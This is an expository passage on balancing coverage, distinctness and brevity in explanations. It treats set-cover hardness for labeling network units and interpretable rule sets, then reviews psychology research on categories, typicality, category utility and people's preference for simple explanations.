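Once the weights or limits are set, we still have to find the explanation that best satisfies them. In the simplest version, we use only labels that apply to no images except those that activate the unit, and look for the fewest labels that, joined with "or", cover all of those images. This is the set cover problem, which *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) defines as follows: given a collection of sets that together contain all of some elements, find the smallest selection of those sets that still does. Here the elements are the images that activate the unit, and each set consists of the images that one label applies to.

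Set cover is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Mathematicians usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. One known NP-hard problem is to put cameras at the fewest road junctions so that every road has a camera on at least one end. This becomes a set cover problem if each road is an element and each junction is the set of roads that meet there. The smallest set cover is then the smallest choice of junctions, so a fast algorithm for set cover would also solve the camera problem quickly. The same kind of translation turns any set cover problem into a labelling problem, with elements as images and sets as labels, so finding the shortest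 complete explanation is at least as hard as set cover. Nobody yet knows whether any NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, which is the question of whether P equals NP.

The difficulty is mainly with long explanations. Zhou and colleagues' vocabulary of 1,197 labels allows about 285 million combinations of three labels, which a computer can try one by one, but about 1.6 × 10²⁴ combinations of ten, which are too many to try.

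For longer explanations the usual method is a greedy algorithm:

1. Choose the label that covers the most members.
2. Choose the label that covers the most members not yet covered.
3. Repeat the second step until every member is covered.

The result can be longer than necessary. Suppose a unit is active on eight images of dogs, four of cats and two of rabbits. Half the animals of each kind are black and half are white, and no label in the vocabulary applies to any other image. The greedy algorithm picks "dog" first, because it covers eight images while "black" and "white" cover seven each. It then picks "cat", which covers four new images while the colours cover three each, and then "rabbit". This explanation uses three labels, but "black or white" would have covered all the images with two.

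The greedy explanation is at most about ln n times as long as the best one, where n is the number of members to cover. Suppose the best explanation has k labels. Together they cover every member, so at any stage at least one of them covers at least 1/k of the members that remain. The greedy choice covers at least as many, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of them uncovered. After t steps, fewer than n·e^(−t/k) members remain. Once t reaches k·ln n, fewer than one member remains, so all are covered. For a unit with 1,000 members, ln n is about 6.9, so if the best explanation has five labels, the greedy one has at most 35.

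No fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that approximating set cover to within (1 − α) ln n is NP-hard for every α above zero. Unless P equals NP, any fast algorithm will therefore return a selection almost ln n times as large as necessary on some problems. Uriel Feige had proved the same limit in 1998 under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. These results concern worst cases, and real images and labels may be much easier. The theory explains why labelling software uses shortcuts, but it does not show that the software's labels are several times too long.

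Distinctness also leads to set cover, this time of the objects a description must rule out. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* is about software that describes one object so that a listener can pick it out from others nearby, for instance as "the small black dog". The paper treats each property as the set of other objects it rules out. A description works if its properties together rule out all of them, so the shortest description is again a smallest set cover. In the ten-image example, "toy" rules out the live rabbits and "rabbit" rules out the other toys, so the toy rabbit needs both words. The maxims in the title come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* concludes that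 a computer may be unable to meet this requirement if it is taken literally.

Allowing false alarms makes the search even harder. Minimising misses plus false alarms, regardless of the explanation's length, is called Positive-Negative Partial Set Cover. *Hashing for Fast Pattern Set Selection* (2025) explains that this problem is much harder to approximate than set cover because each false alarm counts only once, however many of the chosen labels cause it. Suppose two labels cover six members each, with no overlap, and both wrongly apply to the same nine other images. Adding either label alone removes six misses but creates nine false alarms, so it raises the total by three. Adding both removes 12 misses and creates the same nine false alarms, so it lowers the total by three. A greedy algorithm that adds one label at a time, and only if it lowers the total, would add neither.

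Bien and Tibshirani sidestep this difficulty by charging for a wrongly covered image once for each prototype that covers it. The two labels would then bring 18 false alarms. This overstates the damage, but it lets the algorithm price each prototype independently of the others, and it also lets the problem split into a separate one for each digit. Their own greedy algorithm adds whichever prototype lowers the total cost most and stops when none does. In the ten-image example with λ = 1, where "toy and rabbit" counts as a single candidate that costs two words, it would add "dog" and then "cat" and stop there, because covering the toy rabbit would cost two and save one. (No image in that example is wrongly covered twice, so both ways of counting give the same costs.)

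A related problem, Red-Blue Set Cover, requires full coverage and minimises false alarms. A high enough penalty for misses has the same effect as requiring full coverage. *Parameterized Approximation for Minimizing Uncovered Elements and Unsatisfied Constraints* (2026) uses this fact, setting the penalty for one miss above the total penalty for all possible false alarms, so that leaving out a member never improves the result. At the other extreme, *Maximizing the Margin between Desirable and Undesirable Elements in a Covering Problem* (2025) studies a problem in which the algorithm may ignore any part of the data where the penalty for covering it exceeds the gain. For labels, this would mean openly leaving some of a unit's members unexplained.

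### When there is no conflict

An expression is best on all three criteria when it applies to every member and to nothing else in the test set, and no other expression is shorter. "Pet" is such an expression for the pets unit of Oikarinen and colleagues.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for half of this condition. The test looks for SAE features that are active together on exactly the images of a concept people already have, such as "tiger". It collects every feature that is active on all the tiger images, then finds every image that activates all of those features. If all of these images show tigers, the features match the concept. Otherwise, no combination of simultaneously active features in that SAE can match it.

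The same test works with words instead of features if explanations use only "and". The nine dogs and cats in the example have only the word "animal" in common, and "animal" also applies to 21 other images, so no "and" explanation picks out only the nine. All ten members have no word in common. The test does not show whether an explanation is short, and an exact match may need many words.

An arbitrary set of images is unlikely to have an exact explanation in a few words, because there are too few short explanations. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument that if each concept must have its own combination of at most k features, the number of combinations limits the number of concepts. The same reasoning applies to labels. Zhou and colleagues' 1,197 labels yield about 286 million explanations with up to three labels joined by "or", but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten images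 from 100, so at most one choice in 60,000 can have an exact explanation of this kind. However, what a network learns is not arbitrary, and people have words for many of the things that are useful to recognise, so the conflict should be mildest where the network's concepts resemble human ones.

Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on the vocabulary. The dogs, the cats and the toy rabbit might all have soft fur and a round face. If the vocabulary had a label for that look, the explanation would no longer need a list.

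Inventing new words does not remove the conflict entirely, because it shortens explanations only by enlarging the vocabulary. If a vocabulary had a separate word for every possible choice of ten images, every explanation would be one word long, but picking that word would take about 44 yes-or-no choices. Picking four of Zhou and colleagues' labels takes about 41.

Changing the opposing concepts also moves the frontier. If the 21 other animals are removed from the test set, "animal" has a distinctness of 1 and still covers nine of the ten members. "Dog or cat" is then no longer on the frontier, because it is longer and no better. "Animal or rabbit" picks out exactly the ten members, so a perfect explanation takes two words instead of four. If the nine other toys are removed instead, "dog or cat or toy" is exact. A claim that a unit cannot have a short and accurate label therefore always applies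 only to a particular vocabulary and set of alternatives.

### Rule sets and text clusters

Researchers who build classifiers out of readable rules have run into the same conflict. A typical rule is "if the patient smokes, has a respiratory illness and is at least 50, then lung cancer". The rules for a disease together describe it, and the other diseases are the opposing concepts. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, choose rules by maximising a weighted sum of seven terms, which reward:

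1. fewer rules
2. fewer conditions in the rules
3. less overlap between rules for the same class
4. less overlap between rules for different classes
5. at least one rule for every class
6. fewer inputs to which a rule assigns the wrong class
7. more inputs to which at least one rule assigns the right class

The first two terms measure conciseness, the sixth measures distinctness, and the seventh measures coverage. Overlap is an addition. If an input fits both a rule for asthma and a rule for diabetes, a reader cannot tell from the rules alone which condition the classifier will predict.

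The fifth term protects small classes, which a measure of total coverage can neglect. On records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases, an earlier method designed to produce few, short rules produced 11, none of them for the two rare blood cancers. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method produced 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions, covered all six diseases, and left 13% of patients without a rule. A third method, CN2, needed 38 rules with an average of 9.8 conditions and left 14% without one. Lakkaraju and colleagues' rules classified patients slightly less well than CN2's, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.65.

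Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that exact optimisation is NP-hard and that their algorithm's expected score is at least about two-fifths of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because they subtract each penalty from a large constant to keep every term positive, and an empty set of rules incurs no penalties. With 1,000 inputs, 100 candidate conditions and equal weights, an empty set would score more than 99.9% of the maximum. The quality of the rules therefore depends on the choice of weights. The researchers searched for weights that gave the most accurate classifier while leaving at most 15% of inputs uncovered and using at most 15 rules, among other limits. So although the method maximises a weighted sum, they used limits to choose the weights.

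*Diverse Rule Sets* (Zhang and Gionis, 2020) explicitly combines the two approaches by limiting the number of rules and, within that limit, maximising the sum of their quality and a weighted measure of how little they overlap. Zhang and Gionis mention a well-known trade-off between a rule's accuracy and the number of inputs it covers. Their quality score multiplies a measure of how well a rule singles out its class by the square root of the number of inputs it covers correctly, so correctly covering four times as many inputs only doubles the score, all else equal.

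*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a formulation called CDPR, which maximises the number of inputs that fit at least one rule, subject to four limits: a minimum accuracy for each rule, and a maximum for the conditions per rule, the number of rules and the overlap between any two. The main algorithm is greedy. It repeatedly takes the rule that covers the most inputs and discards the rules that overlap too much with it. The table shows averages over 12 datasets.

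| Method | Coverage | Accuracy | Most conditions in a rule | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDPR, main algorithm | 0.97 | 0.85 | 4 | 7 |
| CDPR, faster algorithm | 0.91 | 0.84 | 4 | 7 |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues' method | 0.35 | 0.82 | 4 | 8 |
| DefragTrees | 0.90 | 0.76 | 10 | 6 |
| RIPPER | 0.31 | 0.80 | 5 | 7 |

CDPR nearly tripled the coverage of Lakkaraju and colleagues' method with rules of the same length and slightly better accuracy. The older method's rule sets could therefore have covered far more of these datasets without longer rules or lower accuracy. The choice of weights is a likely reason for the low coverage. When Lakkaraju and colleagues chose weights under a limit on uncovered inputs, their rules covered 87% of the patients. Antony and colleagues ran the same method with weights between 1 and 500, and coverage ranged from 6% to 89% depending on the dataset.

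However, two features of the comparison favor CDPR. "Coverage" here includes any input that fits a rule, even if the rule assigns the wrong class, and the minimum accuracy for a rule could be as low as 60%. Some of the extra coverage may therefore have reduced distinctness. The accuracy column doesn't show whether this happened, because it also includes inputs that fit no rule, which receive a default class. On a dataset about bank customers, the older method's rules covered 10% of inputs and CDPR's covered 99%, yet accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.90. Most of the older method's correct answers must have come from the default class, which is adequate for prediction but leaves 90% of the decisions unexplained.

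Research on sorting texts into groups uses similar criteria. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) defines the GoalEx task, in which a user supplies texts, a goal such as "cluster by sentiment", and the number of groups. Each group needs an explanation that is relevant to the goal and true of the texts in that group but not of the other texts. The groups should also overlap as little as possible and together include most of the texts.

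In their method, a language model proposes 30 to 50 explanations, a second model decides which texts each one fits, and an integer program selects the required number of explanations. A text that fits none of the selected explanations adds a penalty of 1, a text that fits exactly one adds no penalty, and each additional fit adds λ, which the researchers usually set to 0.5. At that setting, each additional fit adds half the penalty of an omission. The length of the list carries no penalty because the user has already fixed it.

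The four objectives handle the criteria differently:

| Work | Coverage | Distinctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bien and Tibshirani | price per uncovered image | price per wrong covering | price per prototype |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | weighted reward | weighted penalties for wrong classes and overlap | weighted penalties for rules and conditions |
| Antony and colleagues | maximised | minimum accuracy per rule, maximum overlap | maximum rules and conditions |
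| Wang and colleagues | price per omitted text | price per overlap | fixed number of groups |

The agreement is only partly independent, because Lakkaraju and colleagues cite Bien and Tibshirani's prototype method among earlier work on interpretable models, and Antony and colleagues build directly on the 2016 rule sets.

In GoalEx, the opposing concepts are the other selected groups. The second stage puts a text in a group only if the group's explanation fits it, so an explanation is rarely wrong about its own group. But the cost function doesn't penalise a group for being too broad, as long as it doesn't overlap with the others. On encyclopedia articles from 14 known categories, one run produced a "biology" group that included both plants and animals, so the animal category was paired with another group, "lakes", which barely matched it. Wang and colleagues consider the mistake benign, and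 for a rough overview it probably is. A user who needed to tell animals from plants would have had to say so in the goal.

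## Do people describe a category by what its members share or by what sets them apart?

Programs such as GoalEx balance coverage against distinctness because their designers wrote both into the objective function. Psychologists have studied which of the two people attend to when they describe a category. For everyday categories, people mostly attend to both, because the features that members share tend to be the ones that non-members lack. When an experiment separates the two, which one people attend to depends on the task through which they learn the category.

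### Categories without a definition

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "game" cannot be defined by a list of features that all games share and other activities lack. Many games have winners and losers, but a child bouncing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Board games share some features with card games, which share other features with ball games, much as relatives may share a nose, a build or a walk although no trait runs through the whole family. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance. The condition "has a winner" leaves out some games, and a condition loose enough to fit them all, such as "people do it", also fits nearly every other activity.

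Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for attributes shared by all members of ordinary categories. They chose 20 members each of furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing, ranging from obvious ones (a chair) to odd ones (a telephone, as furniture). They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false and filled in obvious omissions. Four of the six categories had a single attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. In three of those four, the shared attribute also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" applies to bread as well as fruit.

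Each member then received a family resemblance score. An attribute earned one point for every member of the category that had it, and a member's score was the total for all its attributes. These scores correlated strongly with earlier ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. For fruit the figures were 16 and none. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people insist a category must have a definition, even when they can't produce one, because they think of typical members such as cars and trucks, which have a lot in common, and forget about elevators.

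Typical members also share fewer attributes with other categories. Rosch and Mervis had students describe 15 pictures of chairs, along with pictures of sofas, stools and cushions. The more attributes a chair shared with the sofas, stools and cushions, the less typical other students thought it was (a correlation of −0.67). For cars, compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −0.86.

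Members that resemble the rest of their category more also tend to differ more from neighbouring categories, so these correlations can't show which of the two makes a member seem typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories in which they could vary each factor separately. The members were strings of five characters, such as JXPHM, XPHMQ and PHMQB. In one set, no string shared letters with the opposing category. Students made 2.8 errors on average in learning the strings that most resembled their own category, and 5.5 on those that least resembled it. In another set, every string resembled its own category equally, but some shared letters with the opposing category. Students made 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most. They also ranked the strings with the least overlap as the most typical.

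Each influence therefore has an effect on its own. When the two conflicted, neither errors nor typicality rankings differed reliably, although students were still faster to recognise the strings with less overlap. With only about ten students per condition, this is weak evidence that the two influences are equally strong.

People also disagree about what belongs to everyday categories, a problem that made-up strings avoid. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided on two occasions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. Measuring coverage and distinctness requires a settled list of members, so the same description of furniture can get different scores depending on who drew up the list.

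### Common features and telling features

Psychologists measure both what a category's members share and what sets them apart. Category validity is the probability that a member of the category has a given feature, P(feature | category), and cue validity is the probability that something with the feature is a member, P(category | feature). If the feature is offered as an explanation of the category, the explanation applies to exactly the things that have the feature, so category validity is the same as coverage and cue validity is the same as distinctness.

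The features that members of a category share can differ from those that set the category apart. For example, a neighbourhood might contain 100 things: 60 objects such as chairs and cars, 20 dogs (including four poodles), and 20 other animals.

| Feature | Dogs with it (of 20) | Other things with it (of 80) | Category validity for "dog" | Cue validity for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has eyes | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.50 |
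| barks | 18 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| has a curly coat | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

Having eyes is the most common feature of dogs, but half the things with eyes are not dogs. Barking is slightly less common and always identifies a dog. A curly coat identifies a dog just as reliably, but most dogs don't have one. How common a feature is among dogs (its category validity) helps predict what a dog will be like, while how reliably it identifies a dog (its cue validity) helps pick dogs out.

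### Why people say "dog" and not "animal" or "poodle"

Most people who see a picture of a kitchen chair call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. Psychologists call this preferred middle level the basic level. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) reviews evidence that people recognise objects fastest at this level and that children use its names earlier. These names also tend to be shorter and more common than those of broader or narrower categories. Corter and Gluck think the short names result from the categories' usefulness and don't explain why people prefer them.

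Neither validity can explain the preference alone. Everything that barks is an animal, so the cue validity of barking can't fall when we move from "dog" up to "animal". Cue validity is therefore always at least as high for the broadest category. Category validity generally favours narrower categories. Suppose that all four poodles in the neighbourhood bark, as do 18 of the 20 dogs but only 18 of the 40 animals. "Poodle" then has the highest category validity.

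Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a measure that can favour the middle. They asked how much better someone could guess a thing's features after learning its category. Suppose the guesser says that a feature is present as often as it actually occurs, which is roughly how people behave in guessing experiments. Without knowing the category, the chance that the feature is present and the guesser says so is P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². For a known member of category c, it is P(f | c)². The category's utility is the gain, added up over all the features and multiplied by the proportion of things that belong to the category:

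CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

The P(f)² term removes credit for features that everything has. In Corter and Gluck's example, all tabloids use black ink, but all other newspapers do too, so the ink adds nothing to the usefulness of the category "tabloid". The P(c) term lowers the score of categories too small to come up often.

To apply the formula to the neighbourhood, we add two more features, tail-wagging and fetching sticks. Each occurs in as many dogs, poodles and other things as barking does.

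| Category | Proportion of all things | Gain summed over the five features | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| dog | 0.20 | 3.21 | **0.64** |
| poodle | 0.04 | 4.74 | 0.19 |

Learning that something is a poodle tells you the most about it, but few things are poodles. "Animal" applies to far more things and tells you less about each. "Dog" has the highest utility, though only because dogs have several features of their own. If barking were the only one of the three on the list, "animal" would have a higher utility than "dog", 0.41 to 0.33.

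A little algebra shows how the formula combines the two validities. By Bayes' rule, it is equal to

CU(c) = Σ P(f) × [P(f | c) × P(c | f) − P(f) × P(c)]

The first product in the brackets is category validity (coverage) times cue validity (distinctness). The second is what this product would be if the feature and the category were unrelated. A feature therefore adds most to a category's utility when it is common overall and the product of its coverage and distinctness is well above chance.

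Corter and Gluck tested the measure on lists of features that people had given for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. In all nine comparisons, the basic category (apple, chair, guitar and so on) had a higher utility than the categories above and below it. However, the top category could not have scored well, because it made up the entire population and learning that an apple was a fruit gave the guesser no new information. When Corter and Gluck added an invented second top category for contrast, the basic category had the highest utility in only five of the nine comparisons, and "fruit" had a higher utility than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When the invented category shared two features with fruit, such as sweetness, "apple" and "peach" again had higher utilities than "fruit". The measure therefore needs a realistic set of alternatives to identify the best name.

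Made-up categories allow a cleaner test because the experimenter controls all the alternatives. Murphy and Smith taught people names for imaginary tools at three levels, then had them check whether a drawing matched a name.

| Level | Category utility | Average time to confirm a match |
|---|---|---|
| narrow | 0.30 | 723 ms |
| middle | 0.47 | 678 ms |
| broad | 0.31 | 879 ms |

Category utility correctly identifies the fastest level, but it gives the other two nearly equal scores even though people were much slower with the broad names. It also did well on an experiment in which Hoffmann and Ziessler built three hierarchies so that people were fastest at the top level of one, the middle of another and the bottom of the third. The measure identified the right level in two of them and tied the top with the middle in the other. A version of the formula that also counts what people learn from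 hearing that something is *not* in the category broke the tie correctly.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on category utility to propose that people learn the categories that carry the most information about the features they encounter. Corter and Gluck warn against treating their category utility formula as a theory of how people learn. The formula doesn't account for how striking a feature is or for people noticing when features go together.

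### Sorting things and guessing their features

A good name can balance the two validities, but a person learning a category may still concentrate on one of them. *Category Learning by Inference and Classification* (Yamauchi and Markman, 1998) compared two ways of learning categories and a mixture of the two. In classification learning, people see a complete item, say which category it belongs to, and find out whether they were right. In inference learning, they see an item with its category name and fill in a missing feature. People learned categories with a family resemblance structure more easily by inference than by classification.

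*Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference* (Chin-Parker and Ross, 2002) tested what classification learners and inference learners each learn about a category. Fifty students learned to recognise two kinds of imaginary bug, Deegers and one other, from drawings that varied in five features, including the legs, tail and eyes. Each bug differed from the ideal of its kind in exactly one feature, so every typical Deeger feature appeared in 80% of Deegers. Three of these features appeared in 20% of the other kind, and two appeared in 80%. All five therefore had a category validity of 0.8, but the first three had a cue validity of 0.8 and the other two had a cue validity of 0.5.

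Afterwards the students saw pairs of Deegers and chose the more typical one. In the critical pairs, both bugs had four of the five typical features, but one had all three telling features and the other had only two. A student who judged only by what Deegers have in common would have no reason to prefer either bug. Students who had learned by classification chose the bug with more telling features 79% of the time. Those who had learned by inference chose it 56% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing.

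In other pairs, one bug had more typical features overall and the other had more telling ones. The classification group chose the more typical bug 35% of the time and the inference group 57%. That difference was only marginally significant, but the students' confidence ratings differed clearly in the same direction. In a second experiment, where students rated typicality instead of choosing between bugs, classification learners also relied heavily on telling features, and inference learners relied on them much less.

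This fits the two measures. You need features with high cue validity to name a bug's category, but to fill in a Deeger's missing legs you need to know which legs Deegers usually have, whether or not other bugs have them too. The questions in the inference task may account for part of the result, though, because the missing feature was always one that fitted the ideal. The inference learners might have paid more attention to individual bugs if they had sometimes had to supply a Deeger's unusual feature.

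Chin-Parker and Ross also sharpened the contrast by deliberately making some of the bugs' common features useless for telling the two kinds apart. But in the natural categories that Rosch and Mervis studied, the members that best represented a category also tended to have the least in common with its neighbours, so a person who learned what members share would also learn much of what sets them apart, and vice versa. People also learn real categories by doing both tasks, often over years. The experiments show that a task can shift attention between common and distinguishing features, but not how much two people's ideas of a dog would differ.

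### How the opposing category changes the description

Chin-Parker and Ross gave half their students Deegers and Lokads, and the other half Deegers and Koozles. Lokads shared two typical features with Deegers, and Koozles shared a different two. Of the five features typical of Deegers, the first three set them apart from Lokads and the last three from Koozles. As a result, the best Deeger for telling Deegers from Lokads was not the best one for telling them from Koozles. A Deeger that lacks only the fifth feature has all three features that distinguish it from a Lokad, but only two of the three that distinguish it from a Koozle.

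What people learn a word to mean may depend on the alternatives they learn it against. Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) point out in *The role of contrast in category learning* that being told something is a square also means being told that it is not a triangle, and that different people may learn the word against different alternatives. Someone who learns "square" against triangles can just count sides, but someone who learns it against oblongs has to compare the lengths of the sides, since both shapes have four.

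*Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* reports that changing only the response options systematically distorted people's memory of a category. This happened with energy sources and political categories as well as with invented ones.

Requests for an explanation usually imply a contrast too. In an example from *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, a good answer to why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake mentions something about Alex, such as having skipped lunch. An answer to why Alex ate the cake rather than the fruit should mention something about the food. In *Contrastive Constraints Guide Explanation-Based Category Learning* (2017), Chin-Parker and Cantelon similarly argued that the contrast between categories guides which features people learn when they explain why items belong to a category. They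 also replicated an earlier finding that this kind of explaining helps people discover patterns.

### Explaining and exceptions

*The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) reported the earlier finding that people who explained were more likely to find a pattern that accounted for many items, even when a narrower pattern was easier to spot. The experiment drew on philosophers who hold that explaining something means showing that it is an instance of a broad pattern. If they are right, explaining should cause problems when the pattern has exceptions.

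Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this prediction on 240 people, who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into Daxes and Kezes. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could succeed by memorising which colours were Daxes. Daxes also had features suited to cold climates, such as heavy insulation, and Kezes had features suited to warm ones. This pattern always held for half the participants. For the other half, one Dax and one Kez swapped climate features in every round. While studying each vehicle, some people explained aloud why it might belong to its category, and others said aloud whatever they were thinking. Each person continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds.

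When the pattern was unreliable, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In later tests, the explainers made fewer mistakes than those who thought aloud about which climate features went with which category, but more about the colours.

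The unreliable pattern, "built for the cold", applies to four of the five Daxes and one of the five Kezes, so its coverage and distinctness are both 0.8. A list of the five Dax colours scores 1 on both, but it has five items and no theme. The explainers tended to favour the short description despite its exceptions, although the task rewarded the list.

Another experiment, with 164 people, used descriptions of individuals who rarely or frequently gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted how often someone gave, either perfectly or with two exceptions, and each person's name and photograph identified them uniquely. This time the comparison group expected to explain the same behaviour later, so both groups had equal reason to think that an explanation existed. As before, explaining made no reliable difference when the patterns were perfect and increased errors when they had exceptions.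 The extra errors were mainly on the exceptions, and explainers were still making more errors in the fifth and last round.

Both experiments measured what people learned, not what they said in their explanations. Williams and colleagues had meant to record the explanations, but a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings. The explainers may have mentioned the exceptions and still failed to remember them, so the results don't show that people leave exceptions out of their explanations.

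The researchers also chose conditions in which explaining was likely to do harm. In the vehicle experiment, nothing connected a colour to its category, and the exceptions changed from round to round, so participants had no reason for them to discover. Real exceptions often have reasons. Penguins don't fly, for example, but they swim with their wings, and someone who asks why may learn more about wings than someone who memorises a list of flightless birds. Williams and colleagues note that explaining an anomaly can reveal a new regularity, as sometimes happens in science. They add that it can be better to ignore exceptions when observations are noisy, because an apparent exception may only be an error in the data.

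## How long an explanation do people prefer, and how much of it can they use?

The explainers in Williams and colleagues' experiments favoured a short pattern over a list that would have served them better. How much accuracy people will give up for brevity depends on whether they are learning a category, choosing between explanations, describing something to a listener or predicting what a model will do. People may also like an explanation that they can't apply correctly, and even one that they like and apply correctly can leave them with a wrong idea of the thing it explains.

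### Categories with short formulas

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) tested whether people learn a category more easily if a short logical formula describes it. The category members were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in size, shading, shape and number. With three yes-or-no features, such as large, dark and round, there are eight possible amoebas. The table shows two categories that each contain four of the eight.

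| Members | Shortest formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| every amoeba whose nucleus is not large | NOT large | 1 |
| the amoeba with none of the three features, and the three amoebas with exactly two | (large AND ((dark AND NOT round) OR (round AND NOT dark))) OR (NOT large AND ((dark AND round) OR (NOT dark AND NOT round))) | 10 |

Each mention of a feature, with or without NOT, counts as one term. Listing the four members with all their features takes 12 terms in either case. A formula makes the first description much shorter but hardly shortens the second. Feldman calls the length of the shortest formula the category's Boolean complexity, after George Boole, the logician whose algebra combines sets with AND, OR and NOT.

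The experiments covered 76 categories and 215 people. For each category, participants studied all the member and non-member amoebas on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the same amoebas one at a time from memory. They made more mistakes when the category had a longer formula, and fewer when the members were the smaller group. "Large AND dark" and "large OR dark" both have two terms, but the first applies to a quarter of the amoebas and the second to three-quarters. Together, formula length and group size explained about half the variation in accuracy. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, attributed almost 20% to group size, which leaves about 30% for length.

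Feldman's formula lengths also exactly matched a difficulty ranking from 1961, and so seemed to explain it. Three psychologists had ranked all six types of category that contain four of eight possible items. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally difficult, and finally type VI. But *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) showed that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible, and that the lengths of the shortest formulas do not match the ranking.

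| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's formula length | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Corrected length | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Separate cases | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

For type III, Feldman used a six-term formula equivalent to "(NOT large AND NOT (dark AND round)) OR (large AND NOT dark AND round)". The same four amoebas satisfy "(NOT large AND NOT round) OR (NOT dark AND round)", which has only four terms. Types II and III therefore both need four terms, although people find type II easier.

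Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also question why a formula may use only AND, OR and NOT. If it may also use "either … or …, but not both", the ten-term formula for type VI shrinks to three terms, and the hardest category becomes one of the shortest to describe. In English, its members are the amoebas with an even number of the three features. Boolean complexity thus depends on the vocabulary, just as the length of a unit's label does. People do use such language. In one experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review, participants learned which positions of three switches turned on a light and then described the rule. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest formula in AND, OR and NOT. Every theory predicted that one of the rules would be hard, but people found it easy because they noticed that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". *The Logical Primitives of Thought*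 also reports that, in large-scale learning experiments, people's inferences fitted a rich set of logical operations better than a minimal one.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count the separate cases a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. If a disease always involves a fever and a rash, with or without a headache, the headache drops out and one case remains. This count explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, compared with about 50% for a revised measure that Feldman proposed later. The advantage is modest, the theory is Johnson-Laird's own, and the count is still the same for types II and III. But if the theory is roughly right, joining labels with "or" burdens a reader more than adding conditions with "and", because each "or" usually adds a case.

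Feldman's participants worked from examples, and none of them read a formula. The results therefore show which categories are hard to learn from examples, but they are only indirect evidence of how long a written explanation can be before readers misapply it.

### One cause or several

Psychologists have measured preferences for short explanations more directly by offering people a choice. Lombrozo (*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, 2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When the students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. This choice is reasonable if the diseases are about equally common, because few aliens will have two at once.

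In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two diseases occur independently, about 250 × 220 / 750 = 73 aliens have both, so the pair is roughly one and a half times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 61% of the students chose the single disease, and 39% did when the pair was ten times as likely. As a group, the students behaved as if they gave the single disease a four-to-one advantage at the start and then adjusted about correctly for the frequencies.

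Most of this preference disappeared when Lombrozo gave students the result of the multiplication. Only 17% of those who read that about 73 aliens had both diseases chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving that figure, had less effect: 46% chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61%. People therefore seem to rely on simplicity when they would otherwise have to work out the probabilities themselves.

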